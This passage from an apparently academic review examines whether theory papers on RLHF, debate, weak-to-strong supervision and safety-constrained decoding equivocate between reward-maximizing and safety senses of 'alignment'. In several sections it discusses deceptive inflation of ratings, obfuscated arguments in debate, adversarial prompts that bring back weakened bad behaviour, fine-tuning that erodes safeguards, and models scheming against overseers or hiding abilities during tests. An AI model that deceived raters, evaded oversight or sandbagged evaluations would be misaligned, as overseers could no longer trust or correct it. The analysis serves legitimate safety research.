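Lang and colleagues prove that when apparent value $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and true value $J$ favor different policies, and the observation is a deterministic function of the state of the world, the learned policy must show what they call *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy and $E^-$ the average underestimate, so that $J_{\mathrm{obs}}-J=E^+-E^-$. The learned policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so its $E^+$ must be higher,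 its $E^-$ lower, or both. Deceptive inflation is a rise in $E^+$ that makes a policy look better. Overjustification is a fall in $E^-$ that lowers the policy's true value, as when an agent fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

Knowing exactly what raters believe when they see each log helps the developer, but it is not always enough. If the value of a hidden failure in the example changes to 7 and that of not trying changes to −1, raters still value an empty log at $0.1\times7-0.9\times1=-0.2$ and make the same choices as before. No amount of data can therefore exclude a reward function that assigns a high value to hidden failures. The general theorem describes exactly which changes to the returns leave the choices unaffected. In four small experiments, a learner that took the raters' beliefs into account found the best policy three times and standard RLHF never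 did, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck.

Here the overseer does know less than the system. But the theory defines deception by its effect on the rater, so it doesn't have to model the system's goals. It also assumes that a policy affects observations only through the state of the world, so it doesn't cover an asset manager that simply tells its client the portfolio is growing. Nor does it cover a rater who learns over time to distrust empty logs.

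### Debate as a way to check stronger systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way for people to supervise work that is too long or too difficult for them to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person decides which one won. They assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so their theory didn't show that an honest debater with realistic resources could win.

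Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption for the honest side. In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The judge can also question separate copies of each debater, which must answer consistently without consulting each other. For a task of $T$ steps, an honest debater needs computing time of order $T\log T$, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with $T$. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. A person could supervise the drafting of an enormous contract this way, by ruling on a few disputed passages.

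Real judges disagree, so a second protocol has the debater predict how people would vote. In the paper's example, a system reviews studies on caffeine and learning, and claims that three quarters of people would find a flaw in a certain study. If the opponent disputes this, raters vote, and the claim stands if the result is close enough to the prediction. The number of votes grows with $K^2$, where $K$ measures how strongly small changes in judgments can sway the final answer. The constant is large, and for $K=1$ the protocol as written requires roughly 20 million votes on the disputed step, a figure evidently chosen to make the proof simple.

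This theory covers overseers who are weaker than the system, but it idealizes them too. It counts whatever people would say about a single step as correct, even if nearly everyone is mistaken. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also require that a person with enough patience could have checked the whole argument.

Breaking a claim into parts without writing everything out would save debaters a great deal of work, but it would also let a dishonest debater hide a false claim among the parts. Suppose a number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that proves it is not prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but finding it would require factoring the number. Researchers call this the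 *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it came up in experiments with human debaters before anyone had a theory of it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task. The *prover* divides its claim into $q$ parts, and the *estimator* only gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then earns points by picking a part and saying correctly whether the estimate is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each range a $1/q$ probability of containing a factor. The prover cannot locate the factor either, so it cannot find an estimate that is badly wrong.

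The price is that the estimator can also sink a true argument by casting a little doubt on every part. Honest provers therefore need arguments that are *$\rho$-stable*: if each part is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Suppose that two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of those studies, so $\rho=4$. A chain of 100 claims that must all be true has $\rho=100$. With $d$ levels of subdivision, an honest prover who has a stable argument and can answer every part expects a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, while a suitable estimator holds any prover to

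$$\frac{\Pr[\text{prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

on average. For $\rho=4$ and $d=5$ the honest payoff is only guaranteed to be $1/4096$. To tell honest provers from dishonest ones $\eta$ has to be smaller than that, and the estimator's computing cost grows like $1/\eta^2$, which already contributes a factor of about 17 million.

The main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the six authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version. The corrected result nearly meets the safety literature's requirement that success be verifiable, because a developer can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has worked. However, like most guarantees about reward, it covers only an average over questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) pursues a related idea with a single prover, which would remove the need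 for a competent opponent.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI approached the same problem experimentally. They introduced *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one that stands in for people. The strong models usually did better than the weak ones that supplied their labels. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the loss included an extra term that reinforced its own confident answers. The method worked much less well for training reward models.

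Moses Charikar and colleagues explained in 2024 how a student can outdo its teacher. Their theory treats the task as regression, the prediction of a number. The student keeps its pretrained features fixed and fits a function $f_{sw}$ on top of them to the teacher's labels $f_w$, with squared error as the loss. Assume that the functions it can choose from form a convex set, so that an average of two of them is also available, and that the set contains the true function $f^\star$. Then

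$$\mathbb E\big[(f_{sw}-f^\star)^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[(f_w-f^\star)^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[(f_{sw}-f_w)^2\big].$$

The student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. In the proof, the student is the point of a convex set closest to the teacher, so the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows as in Pythagoras's theorem.

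A small example shows how much of the original problem is left in this version. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the true values equal the inputs, and the student chooses among functions of the form $ax$. A teacher who answers −0.7, −0.6 and 1.3 has an average squared error of 0.18. The best fit to those answers is $a=1$, so the student recovers the true values exactly. A teacher who exaggerates everything by 30 percent answers −1.3, 0 and 1.3 and has a smaller error, 0.06. But the student can represent this exaggeration exactly, so it learns $a=1.3$ and does not improve on the teacher.

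The theorem thus covers mistakes that are hard for the student to imitate. A system more capable than people could presumably imitate most human mistakes easily, as Burns and colleagues warned. Labelers who consistently overrate a harmful plan, as in the earlier example with three responses, would teach it to overrate the plan too. The regression problem usefully keeps a supervisor who is weaker than the student, but it measures success by average error. The student's only objective is to fit the labels it is given, so the problem leaves out the possibility that the student pursues a different goal, which made supervision urgent in the first place.

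### Competition among misaligned models

The boldest change of definition comes from learning theorists who give up on aligning any single model. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a user, Alice, who consults $k$ AI systems before she acts. The systems know things that she doesn't, and each has its own utility function $U_i(a,y)$ for her action $a$ and the state of the world $y$. Alice's utility is $u(a,y)$. The market is aligned, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if some weighted average of the systems' utilities matches hers everywhere:

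$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^k w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } a,y,$$

with weights $w_i\ge0$ that add up to 1 and a constant $c$. Alignment is now a property of a collection of systems, none of which needs to have it. Imagine medical systems that all want patients to get well, each of which also favors the drugs of the company that paid for it. The biases cancel if every company has a system.

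Each provider commits to a way of conversing, and Alice, who knows all of these commitments, responds as well as she can. Collina and colleagues assume that a perfectly aligned system could tell her which action is best. They prove that in every Nash equilibrium, where no provider gains by changing its own system alone, she does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than she would with that system.

Two providers with utilities $u+b$ and $u-b$ show why. Either could switch to a system that tells Alice everything she needs, and she would then take the same best action whichever provider switched. In equilibrium neither provider gains by switching, so neither $u+b$ nor $u-b$ would be higher on average after the switch. Adding the two inequalities cancels $b$, so Alice's own utility $u$ would not be higher on average either, and she must already be getting the best result. Other theorems in the paper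 relax the assumption that she learns the exact best action, or let her test the systems and choose only one.

The crucial assumption is that the biases cancel. In one experiment, Collina and colleagues made 100 variants of a prompt for judging ethical scenarios, and a weighted average of the judgments matched the original much better than any single variant did. But random rewordings of one prompt are close to the easiest case for this assumption. If all providers profit when users spend more time with their products, no weighting removes that bias, and $\varepsilon$ is large. The theorem also doesn't cover providers that coordinate, since an equilibrium only rules out gains from acting alone.

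Unlike most theory about RLHF, this model assumes that the systems, or the companies behind them, have their own goals and choose what to tell the user accordingly. But the systems can only talk, and Alice, the user, makes every decision herself. The model therefore doesn't cover a system that could act without her or stop her from consulting the others.

### Where a system's aims come from

None of these theories explains how a trained system comes to have its aims. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the robot its proxy, the competing models start with utility functions, and the debate theorems assume that the debaters try to win.

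Some researchers acknowledge this gap in their own papers. Lang and colleagues distinguish the deception they study, which the training signal rewards, from the hypothetical case of a system that behaves well while it plans a later takeover. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually train a system for a limited time and then release it with its parameters fixed. Such a system isn't explicitly maximizing anything when people use it, though it might behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to establish when such a system would be safe.

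## What theory papers claim about safety

If theorists had confused the two senses of "alignment", one would expect to find them arguing like this:

1. Making advanced AI safe requires alignment.
2. This method achieves alignment.
3. So this method makes AI safer.

Someone who accepts the first premise is probably thinking of the safety sense of "alignment", but the theorems establish the second premise only in the reward sense. An argument that changes the meaning of a word partway through is an *equivocation*, and its conclusion doesn't follow.

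The argument would have a gap even if "alignment" kept one meaning throughout. If safety requires alignment, an unaligned system is unsafe, but partial progress toward alignment does not necessarily make it safer. Similarly, a boat with two holes in its hull can still sink after one is repaired.

### Premises that would make the argument valid

A theorist could repair the argument by connecting reward to harm. That would take four further premises:

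- The reward counts the harms that matter, including those that labelers cannot see.
- Some of the gain in reward comes from a reduction in harm.
- The reduction carries over from the training prompts to the situations in which people use the system, including rare ones and ones that an adversary sets up.
- The system goes on behaving well when nobody can check or correct it.

The premise about where the gain comes from is easy to overlook, because it can fail even with a perfect reward. Suppose that the reward is $r=b-\kappa h$, where $b$ is the benefit of a response, $h$ is its harm and $\kappa$ is the weight on harm. Training then changes the averages by

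$$\Delta r=\Delta b-\kappa\,\Delta h ,$$

so harm falls only if the benefit rises by less than the reward does. With $\kappa=2$, a policy that brings 2 more units of benefit and half a unit more harm gains 1 point of reward. A developer may reasonably think the trade worthwhile, but the system has become more harmful. A reward that measures nothing except harm avoids this problem.

All four premises may be roughly true for an ordinary chatbot. Labelers can see most of the harm that an insult does, and InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect. But Soares and Fallenstein had in mind systems more capable than their overseers, and nobody knows how to establish the premises about hidden harms and unchecked behavior for those systems.

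### Twelve papers

This section compares twelve papers to see whether theorists make this argument. Ten have already come up, including *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which is a later version of the paper on Gibbs sampling. Of the two new papers, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on harmfulness to how responses are chosen, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how further training erodes a model's safeguards.

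This is a hand-picked sample, so it can show that a pattern exists but cannot give rates for the field.

| Paper | Safety or harm in the motivation | Safety claim in the abstract or introduction | Support from the theorem | A qualification in the paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | Human values; refusing inappropriate requests | None | – | Linear reward with fixed features |
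| Wolf and colleagues | False information, abuse, manipulation | Weakened behaviors can be brought back | Yes, under its assumptions | Holds only within the framework |
| Xiong and colleagues | Harmless, honest and controllable systems | None for their own methods | – | Learned rewards contain bias and error |
| Yang and colleagues | Unsafe language or images | None | – | Assumptions may not reflect real models |
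| Huang and colleagues (χPO) | Human values; models hard to control | None | – | The reward model is an imperfect proxy |
| Zhao and colleagues | Failure on unfamiliar inputs | None | – | Feedback covers few possible interactions |
| Huang and colleagues (best-of-N) | None | None | – | Results depend on the proxy's error |
| *Beyond RLHF* | Harmlessness as part of quality | None | – | Assumes that a target model exists |
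| Hanneke and colleagues | Unintended or harmful behavior | None | – | Binary rewards only |
| Springer and colleagues | Loss of safeguards | Harmless fine-tuning degrades safety | In part | Assumes an ideal starting model |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Toxic, deceiving or harmful output | Near-optimal gains on a safety task | Only for the reward used | Systematic errors left to future work |
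| Chittepu and colleagues | Harm in medicine, law and education | Better balance of help and harm | In part, for average cost | A soft constraint on average cost |

### Safety as motivation

Eight of the twelve papers claim no safety benefit for their own results, so they do not take the third step of the argument, and it would be unfair to accuse them of equivocating about it. Zhu and colleagues claim to justify the empirical success of InstructGPT and to offer ideas for better algorithms. Yang and colleagues mention unsafe images once, as a reason to want alignment, and their concluding remarks discuss only why best-of-N performs so well.

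Some papers' opening sentences suggest more than their results support. Xiong and colleagues credit RLHF with making AI systems "helpful, harmless, honest and controllable". The first three adjectives are standard for chatbots, but "controllable" is a stronger claim, since keeping control of a capable system is a large part of the safety problem. None of their theorems is about control. The practical result they highlight, a 34.79 percent win rate on AlpacaEval 2, measures preference on a test of how well chatbots follow instructions.

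Monteiro Paes and colleagues come closest to the suspected argument. They write that language models may produce toxic, deceiving or otherwise harmful output, citing, among other works, a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI. In the next sentence, they explain that developers put models through an alignment step to make sure they behave safely, so that the outputs follow human preferences that "ideally reflect ethical values and social norms". The argument would need the premise that these preferences do reflect such values, but the paper says only that they ideally do. A page later, they treat alignment as maximizing a reward minus a KL penalty. But they don't conclude that their theorem makes models safer. In the abstract, they promise a limit on how much reward a method can gain, and they prove one.

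Hanneke and colleagues also open with harmful behavior, then openly narrow the term: "For simplicity, we call our problem alignment" instead of inference-time alignment. Their abstract ends with the hope that the results might lead toward a complete theoretical understanding of alignment. This is ambitious but not absurd if alignment means picking acceptable responses from a list. But a reader who remembers the opening sentence would take it to mean getting AI systems to act on human intentions, a much broader problem than the theorem addresses.

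### Safety as a dataset

In much recent work, "safety alignment" means training a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them harmlessly. The safety experiment by Monteiro Paes and colleagues concerns this kind of alignment and uses prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset written to draw out harmful answers.

The theorem treats this task exactly like the paper's other test task, summarizing Reddit posts. Replacing the safety reward with the summary reward changes no line of the proof. The theorem applies to rewards in general, so it concerns safety only to the extent that the reward does.

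The size of the gain is also hard to interpret as a measure of safety. The theoretical limit on the gain for this task was 2.764 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores that much higher than another would be judged safer about 94 percent of the time, but both could be dangerous. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so no particular score marks the point at which a response becomes safe. In their limitations, Monteiro Paes and colleagues discuss other objectives, slow estimators and systematic errors in the reward, but they don't discuss how a score on this reward relates to safety.

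### Safety as a cost

Chittepu and colleagues give safety a quantity of its own. They build on Safe RLHF, a method from 2023 in which one model scores the helpfulness $r$ of a response and another scores its harmfulness, or cost, $c$. The policy has to keep the average cost within a budget $\tau$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E[c]\le\tau .$$

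A standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price $\lambda\ge0$ on each unit of cost, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and to maximize $r-\lambda c$ instead. The solution then has the familiar exponential form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta}.$$

As the penalty weight rises, the average cost changes at a rate of $-\mathbb E[\mathrm{Var}(c)]/\beta$, which is never positive. A developer can therefore find the right weight by trial and error, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the average cost is below. This requires only sample responses to a small set of prompts, with no further training of the language model.

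Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, which the reference policy gives equally often, and that $\beta=1$.

| | Helpfulness | Cost | No price on harm | Price of 2.88 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 9% | 24% |
| Safe answer | 1 | 0 | 24% | 66% |
| Harmful answer | 2 | 1 | 67% | 10% |

Without a penalty for harm, the policy gives the harmful answer two-thirds of the time, because labelers rate it the most helpful. A penalty of 2.88 brings the average harm down to a limit of 0.1. Extra helpfulness can no longer offset unlimited harm, so this setup supplies one of the premises the original argument lacked.

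The other premises still depend on the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues fit it with the Bradley–Terry objective, under which a budget has no fixed meaning. Adding 0.2 to every cost in the example does not change the probability of any labeler's choice, but no policy can then meet the budget of 0.1. To know what a budget permits, a developer needs more information, such as labels marking individual responses as safe or unsafe.

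The budget also limits only the average cost. The paper describes its guarantee as a "soft-constraint interpretation", and an appendix points out that controlling only the expected cost can miss rare but severe failures. Two earlier methods it cites, both of which share authors with this paper, address this by requiring high confidence that a policy is safe or by constraining the whole distribution of costs.

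The exact guarantee holds for the policy $\pi_\lambda$, and Chittepu and colleagues extend it a little too readily to best-of-N. With the example's penalty $\lambda$, the harmful answer scores lowest of the three, so best-of-N returns it only when every draw is harmful. This happens 11 percent of the time with two draws, which is above the allowed limit, and about 1 percent with four. The right penalty for best-of-N therefore depends on $N$, but the calculation of $\lambda$ doesn't include $N$.

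The theorem on estimating the price from samples is valid but very loose. If helpfulness and cost both lie between −1 and 1, $\beta=1$, and the search covers prices up to 2, the theorem requires about 670 billion sampled responses per prompt to reduce just one error term to 0.1. The experiments suggest far fewer are enough. For two models with 3 billion parameters, the estimated price fell almost exactly where best-of-N began to meet the budget.

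It is less clear whether the responses became safer. Chittepu and colleagues compared several methods on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. According to separately trained reward and cost models, best-of-N with the estimated penalty on harm had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't change the model's weights. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, best-of-N was about equally harmless with no penalty, the estimated penalty of 0.6, and a penalty of 2.

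They explain this by noting that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings for the two have a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o-mini also rated three other methods, which steer the text word by word, as more harmless when the penalty for harm rose. It can therefore detect differences in harmlessness, and the gains from best-of-N may be small on any scale other than the cost models' own.

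### Negative results about safety

A proof that something is impossible can still apply when "alignment" changes meaning. If every system that is aligned in the safety sense must pass some weaker test, then a system that fails the test isn't aligned in that sense, though passing it proves much less. The impossibility theorem of Wolf and colleagues therefore supports a claim about safety, even though they define alignment only as an average score.

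The mechanism is an update of probabilities. A prompt serves as evidence about which component of their mixture is producing the text, the good one or the bad one with weight $\alpha$. Each sentence typical of the bad component raises its log-odds by at least $\beta$ on average ($\beta$ here measures how distinguishable the components are). After $n$ such sentences the odds are roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta n}.$$

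With $\alpha=1$ percent and $\beta=1$, ten sentences are enough to make the bad component 99 percent likely. If training reduces $\alpha$ to one in a million, the attack takes 19 sentences, so making the behavior 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the attack's length.

Wolf and colleagues prove related results for other defenses. A fixed opening prompt that tells the model to behave well offers only limited protection, a user can spread the attack over a conversation, and picking the best-behaved of several responses does not guarantee alignment. They also use their proof method to write prompts that make real LLaMA models misbehave. Their warning that weakened behaviors can return fairly describes what they prove under their assumptions. A model that adopts a malicious persona on request does what the user intends, so calling it misaligned assumes that the user's intentions are not the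 ones that count. Developers who train models to refuse evidently make that assumption.

Springer and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can weaken its safeguards, and they try to explain why. Earlier work suggests that the safeguards depend on a small number of directions in the model's parameter space, so one would expect fine-tuning on unrelated material to leave them mostly intact. In a model with a billion parameters, a random update has only about one ten-millionth of its squared length inside any given set of 100 directions.

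Their explanation is that training doesn't move in a random straight line. Suppose that it starts out with no motion in the sensitive directions, but that the curvature of the new task's loss bends its path toward them with a constant acceleration $\gamma$. After time $t$ the model has moved $\gamma t^2/2$ in those directions. The damage grows with the square of that distance, so if $\lambda$ now stands for the sensitivity of the safeguards, it is about

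$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\Big)^2=\frac{\lambda\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, at least early on. This would explain why some safeguards seem to hold and then suddenly fail.

The theorem, however, defines damage as a fall in the likelihood of a set of reference responses, which can overstate or understate a loss of safety. Suppose that a model refuses a dangerous request with one wording 90 percent of the time and another wording 10 percent of the time, and that fine-tuning reverses the two. The measured loss is 1.76, although every answer is still a refusal. Now suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to 0.1 percent of such requests before fine-tuning and 1.1 percent afterward. Harmful answers have become 11 times as common, but the measured loss is less than 0.01. Because a safe system may change its wording, the reasoning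 that works for Wolf and colleagues doesn't apply here.

Springer and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly than their theorem allows. They write that "alignment fragility is not a bug to be patched", but the result holds only if the new task's curvature pushes the model in the sensitive directions. They also hope their work will lead to training methods that take curvature into account, which seems inconsistent with saying that the fragility is not something to be patched.

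### Replacing the word

One can find out which sense a sentence needs by replacing "alignment" with "KL-regularized reward maximization" and checking whether the sentence is still true.

| Statement, shortened | After the replacement |
| --- | --- |
| Alignment seeks higher expected reward near the reference model (Yang and colleagues) | True by definition |
| Alignment that weakens a behavior without removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts (Wolf and colleagues) | Still true under the theorem's assumptions |
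| χPO is an offline alignment method that is provably robust to overoptimization (Huang and colleagues) | Still true if one leaves out "KL-regularized" |
| Models undergo alignment so that they behave safely (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) | True as a description of the purpose; whether it works depends on the reward |
| The alignment problem is to steer learning algorithms toward people's goals and interests (Zhu and colleagues) | False unless the reward captures those goals and interests |
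| The problem definition of alignment does not involve rewards (*Beyond RLHF*) | A contradiction |

Theorems in these papers refer to defined quantities, so calling those quantities something other than "alignment" would not affect the results. The name matters in the sentences about why the work is important, where the older meaning of "alignment" implies a connection to people's goals that would otherwise need an argument.

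The contradiction in the last row shows a limit of the test. *Beyond RLHF* defines alignment by the quality of responses, which is neither the safety sense nor quite the reward sense. Springer and colleagues would need another phrase, perhaps "keeping the reference responses likely". Their main claim would then be that further training makes a model forget some of what it learned earlier, a familiar problem in machine learning. This wording is less dramatic but leaves the mathematics unchanged.

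The replacement can show what must hold for a sentence to be true, but not how readers understand it. Someone who works on RLHF every day may read "alignment" only as the name of a training step.

### The same mathematics under a neutral name

Zhao and colleagues hardly use the word "alignment", so their paper serves as a comparison. They study the same objective as Xiong and colleagues, and the two papers share two authors, Chenlu Ye and Tong Zhang.

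Xiong and colleagues write about harmless and controllable systems in their introduction, while Zhao and colleagues write about how many samples a learner needs. Zhao and colleagues do warn that a policy trained on reward alone might "fail catastrophically" on slightly different inputs, but their example is a chatbot that uses too many emoji and too much bold type. They list helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity as the attributes that people rate.

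Neither group claims that its theorems make AI safer. The paper that uses the word "alignment" has a broader opening than the other, but not a broader conclusion. The broader opening may also have another cause, because Xiong and colleagues trained and tested real language models, which gives them more reason to discuss what such models are for.

### What would show that the word mattered

The word "alignment" could have influenced what theorists claim, which problems they choose, or how other people receive their work. Showing each of these effects would require different evidence.

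If the word "alignment" influenced what papers claim, papers that use it would draw more safety conclusions that their theorems don't support than papers that give the same mathematics a neutral name. The twelve papers offer only weak evidence of this. Eight make no safety claim that could be overstated, and the overstatements that do appear are mostly in introductions or concern how far a real result extends. A fair test would take a random sample of papers and have readers judge the claims without knowing which term each paper used.

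To show that the term influenced which problems theorists chose, one would have to know what they would have worked on otherwise. Some might have wanted to work on safety, seen "alignment" used as the name of a training step, and chosen RLHF for that reason. Interviews or a record of topics people considered and dropped could reveal this, but finished papers can't, because someone who chose RLHF for its mathematics or its commercial importance would have written much the same paper.

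The effect of the word "alignment" on reviewers or grant-makers is easier to test. One could show them the same abstract with and without the word and ask how relevant the work is to safety. The twelve papers contain hardly any evidence on this. Chittepu and colleagues work in a laboratory with "Safe" and "Aligned" in its name and thank Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, for support. But their paper is about limiting harmful output, so a funder could have had good reasons to support it whatever they called it.

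The closest thing to a systematic study concerns benchmarks. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues examined what they called *safetywashing*, presenting progress in general capability as progress in safety. They compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general capabilities. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability and with the computing power used in training, so a company could have improved them just by building a stronger model. Ren and colleagues proposed that safety research should pursue goals that can be empirically separated from general capability.

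Their data come from the models of that time, and they did not study theorems. A similar question for theorems is whether they would hold equally well if the reward measured skill at mathematics. The results on RLHF and best-of-N in this group would. General results are often the most useful ones, but this generality means that any safety benefit has to come from the choice of reward, and the theorems take the reward, or the labels that define it, as given.

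## The dispute over the word and the proposed repairs

Some critics object to the word "alignment" even when it misleads no one. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues called it an *empty signifier*, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word that many groups can rally around because nobody has fixed its meaning. Laclau argued that such words help some groups keep power over others, so Kirk and colleagues ask whose meaning ends up in a language model.

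Developers have to settle on a meaning of "alignment" when they collect data, because labelers need instructions. Kirk and colleagues ask dataset makers to state which behaviors they target and who defines them. The target can be broad, as when labelers pick the better output, or specific, such as honesty. Under a *prescriptive* approach, the developer defines the target in detailed guidelines and treats disagreement among labelers as error. Under a *descriptive* approach, labelers apply their own understanding, and their disagreement is part of what the researchers want to learn.

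Theorists also choose between the prescriptive and descriptive approaches, usually without saying so. A Bradley–Terry model with one reward for everybody is prescriptive, because it treats disagreement as noise around a correct answer. If a developer collects descriptive data to learn how people differ and then fits that model, the fitted reward loses those differences. Azar and colleagues start from the share of people who prefer one response to another, which is closer to the descriptive approach.

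Grietzer and Jha (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, worry more about hidden assumptions than about vagueness. They list six problems that people call "the alignment problem". These include preventing AI agents from taking over, making a system's reasoning intelligible, making it good at the tasks people specify, and teaching it a human utility function. Anyone who treats one of these problems as central assumes a theory of how it relates to the others, and using one word for all six makes it easy to leave that theory unstated.

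Grietzer and Jha's main example is a view they associate with researchers at Berkeley in the late 2010s. On this view, an advanced AI either has a human utility function or is motivated to take over, so teaching it human values is practically necessary to avoid a takeover and practically sufficient for a good future. Grietzer and Jha doubt both claims, because people treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends want, and a system could understand human values without caring about them.

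They find a similar gap between machine-learning researchers who count better task performance as alignment work and safety researchers who dismiss it as capability work with a safer-sounding name. Neither group can persuade the other until both say how they think task performance relates to avoiding AI takeover. For a theorem about RLHF, that would mean stating and defending premises that connect reward to harm.

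### Three ideals that may conflict

Jha and colleagues developed the argument further in 2026. They point out that "aligned" describes a relation, so one has to ask what is supposed to be aligned with what. They find three common answers.

| Ideal | What should be aligned | With what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reliability | Measurable behavior | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | A deployed system in its social setting | An outside moral or social standard |
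| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable system optimizes for | Targets that don't involve a takeover |

They place InstructGPT under task reliability. Much of the later theory fits that category only loosely, because a definition like Yang and colleagues' allows any reward function, including one that matches no developer's intentions.

Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one ideal can set back another. For example, someone concerned about misinformation would welcome training that makes a model invent fewer facts, because they fear harm from incompetence. Someone concerned about takeover is more worried that a competent model will misuse its abilities. They might object that a model with a better grasp of the facts, including facts about its own situation, could scheme more effectively against its overseers or hide its abilities during tests.

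Getting a system to do what people want can also conflict with keeping it from doing what they don't want. Jha and colleagues mention OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which invented facts more often than the earlier GPT-4.5 on a test of knowledge about people. Training a model for better mathematics scores may therefore improve them but also introduce a new fault.

They add that simple logic does not separate these two demands. Let $D(a)$ mean that the system does $a$ and $W(a)$ that its developers want it to. Then

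$$\forall a\,\big(D(a)\to W(a)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\forall a\,\big(\neg W(a)\to\neg D(a)\big)$$

are equivalent, so Jha and colleagues locate the difference in which behaviors people check. Their case is stronger than this suggests. Both formulas are true of a system that does nothing at all, and to require that it do what people want one needs the converse, $\forall a\,(W(a)\to D(a))$. A model that declines every request, which Xiong and colleagues described as a typical result of maximizing a safety reward, passes the first test and fails the second.

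Five recommendations follow:

1. Researchers should keep goals for society separate from the model properties they study. Two people who both fear that humans will gradually lose influence to AI could disagree about training models to flatter users less, since a model that contradicts its users also gives its developer more sway over them.
2. They should be open about disagreements over method, such as how much speculation is acceptable.
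3. Authors should name the thing they are aligning and the measure they use, and conferences should divide alignment into subareas with their own reviewers.
4. Authors should use qualified terms for the stand-ins they study in present systems.
5. Researchers should explain the differences to policymakers. The EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent", but an audit for demographic bias needs different methods from an audit for the ability to self-replicate.

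Jha and colleagues also answer the objection that the three ideals are parts of a single larger one, or differ only in values. They reply that no single ideal can unify aims when an intervention advances one and sets back another. This goes too far, because a drug can help the heart and harm the liver, and doctors still use a single idea of health to weigh the two effects. Jha and colleagues argue more convincingly that the disagreement is partly factual, because almost nobody wants an AI takeover and the people who ignore the risk mostly think it implausible.

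A milder objection is that the ideals can conflict but rarely do. Jha and colleagues concede that some measures, such as filtering training data or having outsiders evaluate models, serve several ideals at once. They say they have found no published argument that the ideals are broadly compatible, but they don't show that conflicts are common. Their examples describe conflicts that could happen, and they list as an open question how often training against invented facts also strengthens the abilities that scheming requires.

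### The case for the broad word

Alignment has always included getting a system to do what its users or developers want. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues wrote about the interests of the operators. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for whom alignment concerns what the people building a system are "seeking to achieve". Even the online discussion *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* includes the concession that "AI alignment" has never referred exclusively to existential risk.

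The word also suited a problem with early language models. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher on existential risk from AI, recalls that GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if a user typed a list of translated fruits and left the last one blank, but it did not follow plain instructions. The model could already translate, and further training got it to do so when asked. This is a small version of the distinction safety researchers had drawn between what a system can do and what it tries to do.

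The same essay argues that "alignment" then stopped meaning getting models to *want* to do what people want and came to mean getting them to *do* it. A model can fail to do what people want just because it doesn't know how, so under the new meaning any gain in ability can count as a gain in alignment. The Gradient's essay says preference training is popular because it makes products people will pay for. It doesn't object to building products but treats this as a different problem from preventing extinction.

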